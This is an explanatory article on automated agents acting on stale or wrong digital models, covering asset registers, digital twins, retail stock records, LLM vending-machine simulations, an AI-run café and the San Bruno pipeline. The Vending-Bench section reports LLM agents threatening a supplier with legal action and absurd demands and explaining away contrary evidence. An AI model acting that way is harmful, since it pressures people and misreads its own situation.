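# Agents that act on digital models that no longer match the physical world

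## What it means for an agent to be right about its model and wrong about the world

Automatic controllers, robots and AI agents rely on digital models to act on physical things. A digital model is any stored or computed representation of those things, such as a database of equipment, a map, a stream of sensor readings or a simulation. An agent is any system that chooses and carries out actions by itself, from a gas pressure regulator to a language model that can operate software tools. If the model is wrong, an agent can choose exactly the action that would be right if the model were accurate and still cause damage. Engineers and computer scientists have written about this problem since at least the 1980s, in connection with nuclear warning systems, aircraft and chemical plants.

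Suppose a water company has a valve on a main that opens as its control signal rises. On Tuesday a fitter replaces it with one that closes as the signal rises, but a clerk doesn't enter the new valve in the company's register until Friday. On Wednesday night the pressure climbs, and the program that runs the network has to cut the flow. It looks up the valve in the register, finds the old type and lowers the signal. The new valve opens wide, and a pipe further down the main bursts.

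The state of the valve in the pipe is the ground truth, meaning the actual physical state that someone would find by looking or measuring. The difference between the valve and its entry is a divergence. On Wednesday the entry was stale, meaning that it had once been correct but the world had since changed. It was also a silent fault, because the wrong data came in the right format with no error message. A physical check, meaning an inspection or fresh measurement made before relying on the model, would have exposed it. Moving the valve slightly and reading the flow meter would have been enough. The program could then have raised a flag, which is a report, with evidence, that its model may not match the world.

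### Registers, feeds and twins

The company's database is an asset register, a record of the location, type, condition and history of an organisation's physical equipment. Official rules for such registers allow the Wednesday problem. Transport for NSW's *Asset Information and Register Requirements* (2016), a standard for public transport equipment in New South Wales, Australia, requires operators to keep the register a true and accurate representation of their assets, but gives them three business days to record maintenance work. An operator that fits a valve on Tuesday and records it on Friday meets that deadline, even though the entry is wrong until then. The standard also divides data into dynamic data, which need continuous updates; periodic data, which need regular updates; and static data, which are recorded once and seldom updated. Static data mostly concern design and configuration,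 so they would probably include the direction in which a valve closes, and few people would think to check that for a recent change.

A common classification is also based on how changes reach the digital model. *Digital Twin in manufacturing* (Kritzinger and Karner, 2018) sorts published systems by their level of integration, and *Digital Twin* (Fuller, Fan and colleagues, 2019) reproduces the definitions. In the narrow sense used in both papers, a digital model is a representation that exchanges no data automatically with the physical object in either direction. The water company's register is an example, since every update goes through a fitter, a job sheet and a clerk. In a digital shadow, data flow automatically from the object to the representation but not back, as when a position sensor on the valve updates a screen in the control room. In a digital twin, data flow automatically both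 ways, so the valve's movement changes the representation and a change in the representation can move the valve. The broad sense of digital model, which includes all three, is more useful for studying divergence because a wrong value misleads an agent however it got there.

The term "digital twin" is used in different senses. Kritzinger and Karner found little literature on twins in their strict sense and more on models and shadows. The US National Academies' *The Digital Twin Landscape* (2024) gives a looser definition, in which a twin takes in data from its physical counterpart, makes predictions and informs decisions, but people may carry the information in either direction. Whether people carry it matters for safety. Automating the flow of data into the model would shorten the gap between Tuesday and Friday, but only for what the sensors measure. A position sensor measures how far the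 stem has turned and can't detect that the valve is of another type. If the flow out of the model is automated, it no longer passes through a person who might have remembered seeing the fitter's van.

The agent in such a system can now be a language model. *Integrating Large Language Model Agents with Digital Twins for Industrial Autonomous Systems* (Xia, 2026) describes prototypes in which the twin gives the language model the current state of the machinery and the functions that turn its output into action. The agent receives everything it has to reason about in digital form. Xia lists this dependence on precise digital representations as one of the design's limitations.

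A sensor feed, the stream of measurements from instruments on the equipment, is the most direct digital model an agent can have. Often no instrument measures the quantity that matters, so software computes a state estimate, which is a value for that quantity based on other measurements and a model of how they relate. For example, software can estimate the pressure halfway along a main from the pressures at its two ends and a formula for friction.

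An agent can test its estimates by predicting what an instrument should read and comparing. The difference is a residual. IFAC's *Terminology in the Area of Fault Management*, a glossary from the field of automatic control, defines a residual as a fault indicator based on the deviation between measurements and computations from the model's equations. It defines an error, by contrast, as a deviation from the true or theoretically correct value. An agent can always compute a residual, whereas it can compute an error only if it has the truth to hand. Let the true flow be x, the meter reading x + e and the model's prediction x + d, where e and d are the errors of the meter and of the model. The residual is then

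r = (x + e) − (x + d) = e − d.

If the program expects 5 litres a second after its command and the meter shows 40, the residual is 35, and something is badly wrong with one or the other. A residual of zero is weaker evidence. It shows that the two errors are equal, and they may be equal and large. Suppose that the meter measures the speed of the water and multiplies it by the pipe's cross-section, and that the prediction uses the same cross-section from the same mistaken register entry. Both figures then come out too high together. The protection against this is redundancy, which means having more independent measurements than it takes to fix the state, so that they can contradict each other. (Power grid operators have formal tests for how large a residual should arouse suspicion.)

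### Five kinds of divergence

No digital model matches its object in every respect, nor does it need to. The National Academies ask that a twin be "fit for purpose", with a level of detail suited to the decision at hand. A register that omits the colour of a valve can still meet that standard. A divergence matters when it affects something on which a decision depends. Such divergences come in five kinds, and a check that finds one kind may miss another.

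| Kind of divergence | Example at the valve | What could expose it |
|---|---|---|
| Stale | On Wednesday the register still lists the valve that the fitter removed on Tuesday. | Comparing the date of the entry with recent job sheets |
| Never correct | On Friday the clerk picks the wrong type from a menu. | Reading the plate on the valve |
| Missing from the record | The fitter also laid a bypass pipe, and nobody entered it. | A site survey, or water that flows when the valve is shut |
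| Attached to the wrong object | The clerk enters the new valve's details under the number of the valve next door. | Matching the number on the tag to the number in the register |
| Right about the state, wrong about the behaviour | The valve is half open, as recorded, but the program assumes half the full flow and this type passes nearly all of it. | Moving the valve and measuring the flow |

Timestamps help only with stale entries, since a mistake that a clerk typed this morning has a recent timestamp. Checking every line of the register won't reveal the bypass, because the register doesn't list it. An entry attached to the wrong object can describe a real valve accurately in every field, but not the valve that is about to move. An inspector who confirms that the valve is half open has checked its state but not its behaviour. Formal data quality schemes use different categories, such as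 completeness and correctness, but they mostly assess the record and are less useful for assessing how equipment responds.

The kinds can also occur together. When the clerk files the new valve under the number of the valve next to it, that neighbouring valve's entry becomes wrong and the replaced valve's entry stays stale.

### Smith on what a proof can show

One of the earliest general statements of the problem came out of worry about accidental nuclear war. In *The Limits of Correctness*, Brian Cantwell Smith (1985) asked whether mathematical proofs about software could rule out a catastrophic accident in systems that launch missiles on warning. He concluded that they could not, for reasons that are mostly not specific to missile systems.

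A computer works on representations, each of which keeps some features of the world and drops the rest. The program behind a set of traffic lights might represent a car as a quantity of metal above a buried detector, plus a typical time to cross the junction. Computation is impossible without dropping detail, but action takes place in the world with all its detail. Cyclists have trouble with such lights because a bicycle contains too little iron to trigger the detector, and Smith once saw the cross traffic get a green light while a slow tractor was only halfway across. In the table's terms, the bicycle is missing from the record, while the tractor is present but the program is wrong about how it moves.

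Computer scientists can sometimes prove a program correct. The proof shows that any system that follows the steps in the program will satisfy a specification, which is a formal description of what the program should achieve. The specification and the program are both formal objects in the terms of the same model, so the proof shows only that they are consistent with each other. For this reason, Smith wanted the field to replace the word "correctness" with "relative consistency". The proof doesn't show that the specification captures what people wanted. If the specification asks for two numbers whose product is C, then when C is 14, a provably correct program can return 1 and 14. The proof also doesn't show that the model fits the world.

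In Smith's leading example of the second gap, the American early-warning station at Thule, Greenland, indicated on October 5, 1960, that a large number of Soviet missiles were heading for the United States. The moon had risen and was reflecting the radar signals, which the designers had not foreseen. Smith argued that a proof would have given no protection, because the program did not fail in terms of its model. He extended the point to simulation, which tests software against a model without testing whether the model matches the world. The point also applies to digital twins, since a plan that works in the twin has been tested only against the twin.

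Smith complained in 1985 that no theory of the relation between model and world existed. Engineers have since at least settled on terms for it. The National Academies distinguish verification, which means checking whether the code solves the model's equations correctly, from validation, which means assessing how accurately the model represents the real world for its intended uses. They add that a digital twin may need continual validation because its physical counterpart keeps changing.

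Smith's argument is strongest against models that leave out a whole category of thing, such as the moon. Much divergence is more ordinary, as with the water company's register, which had a field for the type of valve but held the wrong value. A proof can't detect either problem, but the first requires redesigning the model and the second requires updating it. Smith thought modelling was most likely to succeed in what he called, after the computer scientist Terry Winograd, "systematic domains", where the relevant objects and properties are clearly defined in advance. He gave warehouse inventories as an example, but the entries in an inventory can be wrong even when everything in it is clearly defined.

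### Leveson's process models

The blogger egdaylight compares Smith's paper with a later magazine column by Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, who also wrote that formal verification can show only that two formal models are consistent with each other. Her larger contribution was a theory of accidents that incorporates the gap between model and world.

In *A New Accident Model for Engineering Safer Systems* (2004), Leveson starts from the premise that controlling a system requires a goal, a way to affect the system, a model of it and a way to find out its state. The model, which she calls the process model, may have only one or two variables, as in a thermostat. It contains the required relations among the variables, their current values and the ways the process can change. It can be in software or in an operator's mind, and the same analysis applies to both.

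Leveson argues that accidents most often happen because the process model does not match the actual process. She gives two examples that she says really occurred: software raised the landing gear of an aircraft standing on the ground, and a computer overrode the pilots' attempts to brake because it had not registered the landing. These cases show that such a mismatch can cause accidents, but examples alone cannot show that it is the most common cause.

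The theory is more useful for explaining how a model comes to differ from the world. Some process models are wrong from the start. A Titan/Centaur rocket lost a Milstar satellite because its control software used erroneous values from a tape. Nobody had tested the software with the actual tape because everyone assumed someone else was doing so. Other models become wrong in use, through missing or misleading feedback. At Three Mile Island, the nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, the control panel showed the electrical power to a valve rather than the valve's position. On the first Ariane 5 rocket, the steering software mistook an error message from another unit for flight data and issued an unsafe command. Delays and inferring a state from indirect measurements can also make a model wrong. Leveson also borrows the psychologist Jacques Leplat's term "asynchronous evolution" for a change in one part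 of a system without the necessary changes in the others, as happened on a small scale with the Tuesday valve.

Her account of the 1995 crash of an American Airlines Boeing 757 near Cali, Colombia, shows data attached to the wrong object. The pilots meant to fly to a radio beacon named Rozo, which their paper chart identified as R. One of them typed R into the flight computer, but in the computer's database R was linked to another beacon, Romeo, near Bogotá. The computer steered correctly for Romeo, which turned the aircraft towards mountains.

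Leveson (2026), in *A powerful new approach to loss prevention*, applies the theory to the 2014 explosion at a Shell chemical plant in Moerdijk, the Netherlands. Operators were restarting a reactor with new catalyst pellets and warming it with ethylbenzene. Tests had once shown that the catalyst did not react with ethylbenzene, but its composition had changed over the years and nobody had repeated the tests. Designers and operators still believed a runaway reaction was impossible, so the operators assumed the alarms and pressure swings were normal and added heat. The automatic protection systems worked as designed. Everyone knew what was in the reactor but was wrong about how it would behave, because their knowledge was out of date. In the same paper, Leveson predicts that AI in process control will make human operators' work even harder. She bases this on how computers have already turned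 operators into supervisors of automation, and gives no data on AI itself.

### From wrong data to damage

A wrong entry does harm only if it changes a decision and the changed decision changes what physically happens. If the true state is x and the digital model records it as m, an agent that picks actions by a rule π does π(m), where with a correct model it would have done π(x). If the two actions are the same, the error has no effect. This can happen because the program never uses the wrong field, or because the wrong value falls on the same side of a threshold as the true one. For example, a rule to cut the flow above 6 bar gives the same command at a recorded 8 bar as at a true 7.

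If the actions differ, the outcome depends on the true state, since the command goes to the real valve. Write f(x, a) for the outcome of action a in state x. The error does damage only if f(x, π(m)) is worse than f(x, π(x)), and often it is no worse. Feedback can also limit the damage. A program that lowers the signal a little at a time and reads the flow meter after each step will detect the rise in flow, and can stop long before anything bursts. Smith describes a robot arm that reaches for a wheel on a conveyor belt and uses force sensors to check how accurate its internal model was.

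People can also stop a wrong model from leading to action, as they did at Thule. The system reported an attack, but the officials who assessed the threat knew that the equipment was new, that tensions were low and that the Soviet leader, Khrushchev, was in New York, and they launched nothing. Smith worried about proposed systems that would decide in seconds and leave no time to consider such facts.

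Sometimes luck keeps a wrong model from causing a serious accident. The changed catalyst had already caused similar incidents at other Shell plants, where special conditions prevented an explosion. These milder outcomes of the same divergence did not lead anyone at Moerdijk to correct the belief. A long run without accidents is therefore poor evidence that a digital model is accurate. The number of wrong entries is also a poor measure of danger, since most of them may affect no decisions.

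### Reasoning errors and wrong goals

Two other failures could have burst the same pipe. In a reasoning error, the register lists the right valve and the goal is sound, but the program sends the wrong signal, perhaps because of a calculation error. With a wrong goal, the record and the reasoning are sound but the target is bad. For example, someone has told the program to minimise pumping costs, and it holds a pressure that is too high for the old pipes. Smith's program that factors 14 into 1 and 14 also has a wrong goal, because it meets its specification but doesn't do what anyone wanted. Leveson's scheme also separates the three kinds of failure, treating the goal as its own condition and listing a flawed control algorithm and an incorrect process model under separate headings.

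To find the source of a wrong choice, an investigator can replace the agent's record with the ground truth, change nothing else, and let the agent choose again. If it now chooses correctly, the digital model was at fault. If it doesn't, the fault is in its reasoning or goal. An investigator can find a calculation error in the program's log and a bad goal in its instructions, but the log may not reveal an outdated record. The log of the Wednesday decision contains a successful lookup and a valid inference, and it would have looked the same a week earlier, when the old valve was still in place. A more capable reasoner with the same entry and no other evidence would have sent the same signal.

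These kinds of failure can overlap. Leveson notes that a process model may be part of the control logic, and then the same line of code can be both a wrong assumption about behaviour and a flawed algorithm. An agent with a wrong model also makes a reasoning error if it ignores evidence against that model. For example, it makes both errors if the meter shows 40 litres a second after a command that should have produced 5, and it keeps lowering the signal.

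## Shop stock records and automatic reordering

A shop's computer model of its stock is simple but can become quite inaccurate, even though Smith listed warehouse inventories among the domains where computer modelling is most likely to succeed. The evidence for this is unusually good because shop staff regularly count the goods and compare the result with the computer's figure. In most of these cases, the agent is reordering software. It keeps a stock record, a running total of the units of a product in the shop, and orders more when that total gets low. Retail researchers call the difference between the record and a physical count "inventory record inaccuracy".

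### How a record freezes

The software adds the units in each delivery to the stock record and subtracts each unit a cashier scans. When the recorded stock falls to a set level, known as the reorder point, the software sends an order to the warehouse without anyone having to look at the shelf.

Suppose a shop sells about two packets of a certain tea a day and the reorder point is four. There are ten packets both on the shelf and in the record when a thief takes six. Customers buy the other four, and the record falls from ten to six. The shelf is now empty, so nothing sells and the record stays at six. Because six is above the reorder point, the software places no order. The six missing packets are phantom stock, meaning units that are in the record but not in the shop. Researchers call the resulting standstill inventory freezing, and it can last until somebody notices the empty shelf.

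The shelf runs out when the record has fallen to e, the number of phantom units. If e is greater than the reorder point, s, the record never reaches s and the software never reorders. If e is smaller, the software orders when only s − e units are left instead of s. If the thief had taken three packets, the software would have ordered with one packet left on the shelf, which is half a day's supply. The record would still be three too high after the delivery, because the software would add the new case to the existing figure.

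A record can also be too low. The software then orders too early, and the shop ends up with surplus stock, some of which may spoil. This error is easier to spot than phantom stock because the record turns negative if customers keep buying after it reaches zero. With phantom stock, a record stuck at six looks the same as that of a product that is in stock but hasn't sold that day.

Theft and spoilage make a correct stock record stale, and other errors occur when data is entered. If a customer buys one strawberry and one cherry yoghurt and the cashier scans the strawberry twice, the strawberry record becomes one too low and the cherry record one too high. Correcting records can also introduce errors. *Inventory record inaccuracy in grocery retailing* (Rekik, Oliva and colleagues, 2025) cites a 1960 study of a US government supply facility where the procedures for correcting discrepancies had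 caused about 80% of them.

### How often the records are wrong

*Inventory Record Inaccuracy* (DeHoratius and Raman, 2008) examined nearly 370,000 records from 37 stores of one retailer and found that 65% were wrong. Differences between product categories accounted for 26.4% of the total variance in the errors and differences between stores for 2.7%, which leaves about 71% among individual items. A manager can therefore tell little from the store about how wrong a record is likely to be, and somewhat more from the product category, but has to check individual products to find the bad records.

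Management can still affect accuracy despite the low figure for stores. All 37 stores belonged to one company and presumably followed similar procedures, yet DeHoratius and Raman found that certain auditing practices reduced errors and complex store environments increased them. Accuracy can also differ a good deal between retailers. Rekik and colleagues mention an American clothing chain where about 80% of records were accurate over several counts.

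Their own data come from a large British grocer. They compared records with physical counts in 11 stores, covering about 24,000 products.

| Result of the count | Share of records |
|---|---|
| Record correct | 35.3% |
| Record too high | 39.4% |
| Record too low | 25.3% |

64.7% of these records were wrong, almost the same share as in the American study 17 years earlier. About 90% of all the differences were within ten units, although the extremes ran from 873 units too few on the shelf to 1,384 too many. Such studies count a record as wrong even if it is off by one unit. An error of that size hardly matters when there are 200 units on the shelf, but it matters a lot when the record shows one and the shelf is empty. ECR Retail Loss' *Improving Inventory Record Accuracy Evidence and guidance to boost sales* (2026), a release from an industry research group, warns that a retailer's claim to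 be "95% accurate" can mean almost anything.

Record errors tended to be larger for products that staff handled more. In a regression holding other factors constant, a product with 1% more stock had a record error about 0.5% larger, and products that staff restocked more often also had larger errors. Errors were about 6% larger for perishable goods, since staff have to rotate, mark down and discard them. Products on promotion had slightly smaller errors, which Rekik and colleagues attribute to the closer attention staff pay to them.

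### What a correct record is worth

To measure how correcting stock records affects sales, Rekik and colleagues studied two similar city-centre convenience stores. Both had done a full count about six months earlier. One store then did a new full count, which corrected every wrong record, while the other did not. The researchers compared the two stores' sales of 5,657 products over the two months before and the two months after the new count.

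Sales fell in both stores, but by less in the store that had counted its stock. Average sales per product dropped by about £0.29 there and by about £0.69 in the other store. The difference of £0.40, or 11.2% of average sales after the count, is the paper's estimate of the count's effect on sales. It is a gain relative to what would probably have happened without the count, and it assumes that sales in the two stores would otherwise have fallen by the same amount. Their sales had moved in parallel beforehand, which supports the assumption. But there was only one pair of stores, so a new competitor near one of them could have distorted the result.

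The paper also reports that the whole gain came from products whose record had been too high. Freezing would produce that pattern, because correcting a record from six to zero triggers an order, while correcting a record that was too low adds no stock to the shelf. Products with accurate records showed no gain, which suggests that tidying the store for the count did not cause the increase in sales. This breakdown is weaker evidence than the overall figure, because the regression behind it compares the groups' sales after the count without controlling for their sales before it. Across the 11 stores, products with overstated records tended to be the better sellers, so part of the difference may have existed before the count.

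Other estimates are lower. ECR Retail Loss estimates that companies that prioritize accurate records increase their sales by 4% to 11%. DeHoratius and Raman simulated frozen products and estimated that freezing loses about 1% of sales, which they regarded as a lower bound. In all these estimates the errors reduce sales, but the size of the loss is uncertain by a factor of about ten.

### A record that stores probabilities

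Counting everything every day would be far too expensive, but till data contain evidence about what is on the shelf that the ordinary stock record doesn't use. *Retail Inventory Management When Records Are Inaccurate* (DeHoratius, Mersereau and Schrage, 2008) proposed replacing the record's single number with a probability distribution over the possible numbers of units. In an example from UNC Kenan-Flagler, Mersereau's business school, a product's record might give a 50% chance of five units, a 20% chance of four and a 30% chance of some other amount. After each day's sales and deliveries, the software updates these chances with Bayes' rule, which raises the probability of the amounts that make the observations more likely. It doesn't have to keep the whole sales history, because the current distribution contains all the information in that history about the stock.

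The tea shows how this works. Suppose that demand averages two packets a day and follows a Poisson distribution, the standard model for independent events such as customers who each decide separately to buy. If there is enough tea on the shelf, the chance of a day without a sale is e⁻², or about 13.5%. If the shelf is empty, the chance is 100%. Suppose also that the software starts with a 5% probability that the shelf is empty. After n days without a sale or a delivery, the probability is

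P(empty) = 0.05 / (0.05 + 0.95 × e⁻²ⁿ).

The same formula, with 0.2 in place of 2, gives the results for a slower product that sells once every five days.

| Days without a sale | Chance that the shelf is empty, at 2 sales a day | The same, at 1 sale every 5 days |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 5% |
| 1 | 28% | 6% |
| 2 | 74% | 7% |
| 3 | 96% | 9% |

After two days without a sale of the tea, an empty shelf is the more likely explanation. For the slower product, the probability of an empty shelf reaches 50% only after about 15 days. The probability rises with the number of expected sales that didn't happen. If it starts at 5%, it takes about three missing sales to reach 50%, whether they were due over a day and a half or over two weeks.

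Sales can also make the software less confident that there is stock left. Take another product that sells two a day, with an ordinary record of two units. The software assigns an 80% chance to two units, 15% to one and 5% to none. The shop then sells exactly one. If there had been two units, exactly one customer must have wanted the product, which has a probability of 27%. If there had been one unit, any demand would have produced a single sale, which has a probability of 86%. The chance that the shelf is now empty is therefore about 37%. The ordinary record falls to one, but the software's calculation allows for a second customer who found nothing to buy, whom the till can't register.

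The method has its own digital model, which can also be wrong. The example assumes that demand is steady and that the software knows the average. If roadworks keep customers away from the whole shop, three days without a sale of tea are weak evidence that the tea shelf is empty. The problem is worse if the software estimates demand from recent sales. When the shelf is empty but the record still shows stock, the product sells nothing and its forecast falls, so the software has less reason to find the lack of sales suspicious. Three days without a sale multiply the odds of an empty shelf by about 400 if the forecast is two sales a day, but by only 1.8 if it has dropped to 0.2. The software therefore has to estimate demand from periods when the product was probably on the shelf.

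A reordering agent also needs a model of how errors arise. *Inventory Systems with Record Inaccuracy* (Chehrazi, 2025) models the stock and its record as changing separately. Unseen losses such as theft reduce the stock, while transaction mistakes change the record. The distinction affects what the agent should expect next, because theft leaves fewer goods on the shelf, whereas scanning an item twice does not.

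### Choosing what to count

A probability of 96% is still an inference, and only a physical check can establish the ground truth. The probabilities are useful because they show where a check is likely to pay off. One simple way to rank the products is to multiply the chance that a shelf is empty by the number of sales that the product normally makes each day. After two quiet days the tea scores 0.74 × 2, or about 1.5 lost sales a day. The slow product scores about 0.1 after its 15 quiet days. An employee with time for one count should go to the tea. (Whether any count is worth its cost is a separate question, which comes up again in the discussion of when an agent should check.)

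*Evaluating Count Prioritization Procedures for Improving Inventory Accuracy in Retail Stores* (DeHoratius, Holzapfel and colleagues, 2023) tests such rankings at dm, a European drugstore chain with more than 3,600 stores. Every day, the chain's computers already listed products with suspicious data, such as a negative stock record or an unusually long time without a sale, and employees walked through the store and noted empty shelves. Managers considered the walks inefficient because most of the empty shelves were already at zero in the records, so there was no divergence to correct.

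The researchers had students count 500 products at ten stores, then checked how many of the errors each ranking would have placed near the top. Some rankings used simple rules, such as sorting by recorded stock or by days since the last count. Others used probability models, including the Bayesian record. Checking the top products in the best rankings would have revealed more than twice as many wrong records as checking products at random, and more than eight times as many empty shelves recorded as stocked.

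No simple rule was best at everything. Counting products with high sales, large stocks and past errors worked best for finding wrong records of any kind, because frequent handling produces mistakes. Counting products with low recorded stock worked best for finding unknown empty shelves, because even a small error in those records can mean the shelf is empty. A ranking based on the Bayesian record performed about as well as the best method on every measure, with no statistically significant difference, but for each measure a simple rule did equally well. A retailer with one clear goal may therefore not need the Bayesian ranking, which is more useful to a retailer with several or changing goals.

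A run of days without a sale is a natural trigger for a stock count, and theory supports using it. DeHoratius and colleagues describe a model by Chen (2021) in which a product's stock can drop to zero unnoticed. The best policy in that model is to inspect once the run passes a threshold length. They also describe a field experiment by Chuang and colleagues (2016) that sent auditors to the shelves after such runs, and Rekik and colleagues report that this increased sales.

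The largest recent study replaces the fixed rule with machine learning. Cardiff University (2026) describes a model built from more than 1.3 million stock-audit observations, which six major grocers collected between 2018 and 2022. The model predicts which records are wrong from data that shops already have. According to the university, it correctly identifies genuine errors about nine times out of ten, finds about 19% more of them than leading conventional methods, and flags over 80% of phantom stock before it causes significant losses. If the first figure means that nine flags in ten are right, it should be compared with the roughly 65% that random picks would achieve where about 65% of records are wrong. The figure for phantom stock is more impressive, because early detection limits the loss.

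Some retailers have tried to make counting cheaper. Radio tags that a scanner can read from a distance reduce the errors substantially, though Rekik and colleagues note that some remain. Stanciuc (2026), in *Why the Starbucks AI inventory tool failed at full scale*, reports that Starbucks dropped an AI stock-counting tool in 2026 after rolling it out to 11,300 stores. The head of the company that made the tool attributed the decision to a change of leadership and strategy, so the case is weak evidence about how well machines can count.

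### Language models that run a vending machine

Reordering software freezes because it acts only on its record, without checking other evidence. A language model can in principle read a delivery notice, ask an employee to look in the storeroom and reconsider. *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) tested whether models of the time could keep a simulated vending machine business going. Backlund and Petersson founded Andon Labs, a San Francisco company that gives AI agents businesses to run.

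The vending machine was simulated. The agent started with $500 and paid a $2 daily fee. It ordered goods from suppliers by email, and the goods arrived in a storeroom a few days later. A second program, the sub-agent, stood in for a human worker and moved goods from the storeroom to the machine. The agent could look up the contents of the storeroom at any time, and it received an email when a delivery was available. Each model had five runs of up to 2,000 messages.

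Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the highest average final worth, $2,218, compared with $844 for the one person who tried the task. But every model had runs that collapsed, and the collapses usually began in the same way. The agent received an order confirmation with an expected arrival date. On the morning of that date, it treated the goods as delivered and told the sub-agent to stock the machine, although the delivery might not come until later in the day. The sub-agent reported that the goods were not there. The agent had created phantom stock in its digital model by recording an expected delivery as an actual one.

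At that point the fault was no longer silent. The error report was exactly the kind of evidence that frozen reordering software never gets, and the remedy was to wait a few hours or look in the storeroom again. Instead, the agents found other explanations:

- In its shortest run, which lasted about 18 simulated days, Claude 3.5 Sonnet treated the problem as a system failure and tried to contact a support team that did not exist. It declared the business closed, and when the daily fee continued, it tried to report the charge to the FBI as a crime.
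- In its worst run, OpenAI's o3-mini looked for someone to resolve the supposed delivery problem. It later wrote out its commands as ordinary text instead of issuing them in the required format, and did nothing useful for about 1,300 messages.
- Gemini 1.5 Pro gave up and described itself as down to its last few dollars when it had about half of its starting money left.

Claude 3.5 Haiku made the opposite error. It checked the storeroom once, before the goods had come, and never updated the result. The goods arrived within days, so even this physical check was out of date, but the agent went on acting as if the supplier had taken its money and sent nothing. It emailed the supplier every day with legal threats, and eventually demanded $30,926.50 within one second.

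In one of the runs that recovered, Gemini 2.0 Flash had also declared its business a failure. Hundreds of messages later, it noticed that the delivery email was dated later than its own attempt to stock the machine. It concluded that the goods had arrived after that attempt, sent the sub-agent again and made some sales. Comparing the two dates was enough to correct the digital model, and the runs that did not recover lacked this step.

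Backlund and Petersson found little sign that sales stopped because the agents ran out of memory. Each agent could see only the most recent 30,000 tokens, or word fragments, of its history. But across the models, the day when this memory filled up had almost no correlation (0.17) with the day when sales stopped, and Sonnet's sales stopped on average 51 days after its memory filled up. Agents also didn't always use the records they kept. Sonnet wrote long daily summaries of its stock in a notebook and never read them. Even in its most profitable run, it ordered new goods when the machine ran low although it had supplies in the storeroom.

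These models are now old. Andon Labs wrote that running vending machines had become too easy for the best models in its launch post for a later experiment, reproduced in FeedBagel's *Andon Labs Gives AI Control of San Francisco Retail Store*. *AutoVend* (2026) lists several harder simulations that have followed, including online shops, a supermarket and a version of Vending-Bench that covers a simulated year. The early failures still show how an agent can record an expectation as a fact and then explain away the evidence against it.

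### A real shop and a real café

Andon Labs opened a shop in San Francisco in April 2026 and put an agent based on Claude Sonnet 4.6 in charge. KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco* reports large unnecessary orders, and Shop! Association's *AI Store Manager Makes Some Odd Choices* mentions too many toilet seat covers. Such orders could come from misjudging what was in stock or what customers would want, but the reports give too little detail to tell which.

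More is known about the café the company opened in Stockholm the same month. Its agent, Mona, first ran on Google's Gemini. AP (2026) reports that human baristas made and served the coffee while the agent managed almost everything else, including the inventory.

Willison (2026) quotes Andon Labs' account of the first week, when the agent ordered 120 eggs for a café that has no stove. When the staff pointed this out, it suggested using the high-speed oven, and they had to explain that the eggs would probably explode. These are different kinds of divergence. When it ordered the eggs, the agent either had no accurate list of the café's equipment or didn't consult one. Its second plan relied on an oven that did exist, but it was wrong about what the oven would do to an egg.

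The agent also ordered 6,000 napkins, 3,000 gloves and, for fresh sandwiches, 22.5 kg of canned tomatoes. *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop* (Landymore, 2026) reports an explanation from Hanna Petersson of Andon Labs. A language model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window, and once an old order drops out of that window, the agent can no longer take it into account. It would then underestimate its stock and order the same things again. This fits repeated orders and the days when the café had too much bread. It fits the tomatoes less well, because canned tomatoes were a poor substitute for fresh ones however many were in the storeroom. Where the limited context window is the cause, the remedy is ordinary shop software, which keeps every order in a database.

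Nextgov/FCW's *Meet Mona, the AI Who Runs a Stockholm Coffee Shop* (2026) describes a delivery that its reporter heard about on a visit in June. The agent had arranged it for five o'clock on a Sunday morning without taking the locked door into account. The driver had no key or door code, and there was nowhere to leave the boxes.

By then the agent ran on GPT-5.5, and a barista said it had become much more insistent about stock and double-checked supplies down to the box. He thought the new model was the reason. One employee's impression of one café can't establish that, but it suggests that the amount of checking may depend on the model as well as the setup. The checks hadn't solved the ordering problem. Most of the menu was unavailable that day, and there were no cinnamon buns because the agent hadn't ordered any.

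The café's financial losses are poor evidence about its stock records. The café was still unprofitable in November, and *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can’t turn a profit* (Tuutti, 2026) reports that it made fewer than ten sales on most days and that running the model often cost at least as much as the day's revenue. With so few customers, perfect records could not have made it profitable. Low sales also make phantom stock harder to detect from the till. A bun that sells once every five days could be missing for two weeks before the lack of sales looked suspicious, so the agent has to ask a barista to check.

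## The San Bruno pipeline and the quality of asset registers

A gas company usually has to dig up a street to check its record of a buried pipe, so it may rely on that record for decades. Pacific Gas and Electric Company (PG&E), the main gas and electricity supplier in northern California, had an incorrect record of a pipe under San Bruno, a suburb of San Francisco. The pipe burst on the evening of September 9, 2010, and the gas caught fire. Eight people died and 38 homes burned down.

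*Pacific Gas and Electric Company Natural Gas Transmission Pipeline Rupture and Fire* (2011), the accident report by the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), traces the rupture to a bad weld from 1956. The wrong entry helps to explain why PG&E failed to find the bad weld in 54 years, though the entry didn't cause the defect.

### What the database listed and what was in the ground

PG&E kept its pipeline records in a geographic information system (GIS), a database that stores the location and properties of each segment. For the segment under San Bruno, the GIS listed seamless steel pipe 30 inches in diameter, with a wall 0.375 inches thick and a yield strength of 42,000 pounds per square inch (psi). Seamless pipe has no lengthwise weld that could split. The data had come from accounting records by way of paper survey sheets, and nobody had checked the data against the pipe.

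The real pipe had a welded seam along its length. In one section, the construction crew had also joined six short pieces, called pups, of which PG&E had no record. The NTSB found that five of them did not meet the quality standards of 1956. In the pup that failed, the seam weld went only partway through the wall, a defect that was visible during installation. Over the years, a crack grew from the unwelded part of the seam.

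A second divergence set off the rupture. Technicians were doing poorly planned electrical work at a terminal in Milpitas, about 39 miles up the line, when faulty power supplies caused false low-pressure readings at the valve controllers. The controllers opened the valves, and the pressure at San Bruno rose to about 386 psi, still below the official limit of 400 psi.

PG&E told the investigators that the failed pipe was seamless, because the GIS listed it that way. The pipe had in fact split along its seam, and the broken section was lying in the street about 100 feet from where it had been buried.

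### How the entry affected decisions

US rules require gas companies to identify the threats to each pipeline segment in populated areas, rank the segments by risk and inspect them with suitable methods. PG&E calculated each segment's risk as the likelihood of a failure multiplied by its consequences. The likelihood was a weighted sum of four scores:

L = 0.45T + 0.25C + 0.20G + 0.10D

T stands for damage by third parties such as excavator drivers, C for external corrosion, G for ground movement, and D for design and materials. Seam type affected only D.

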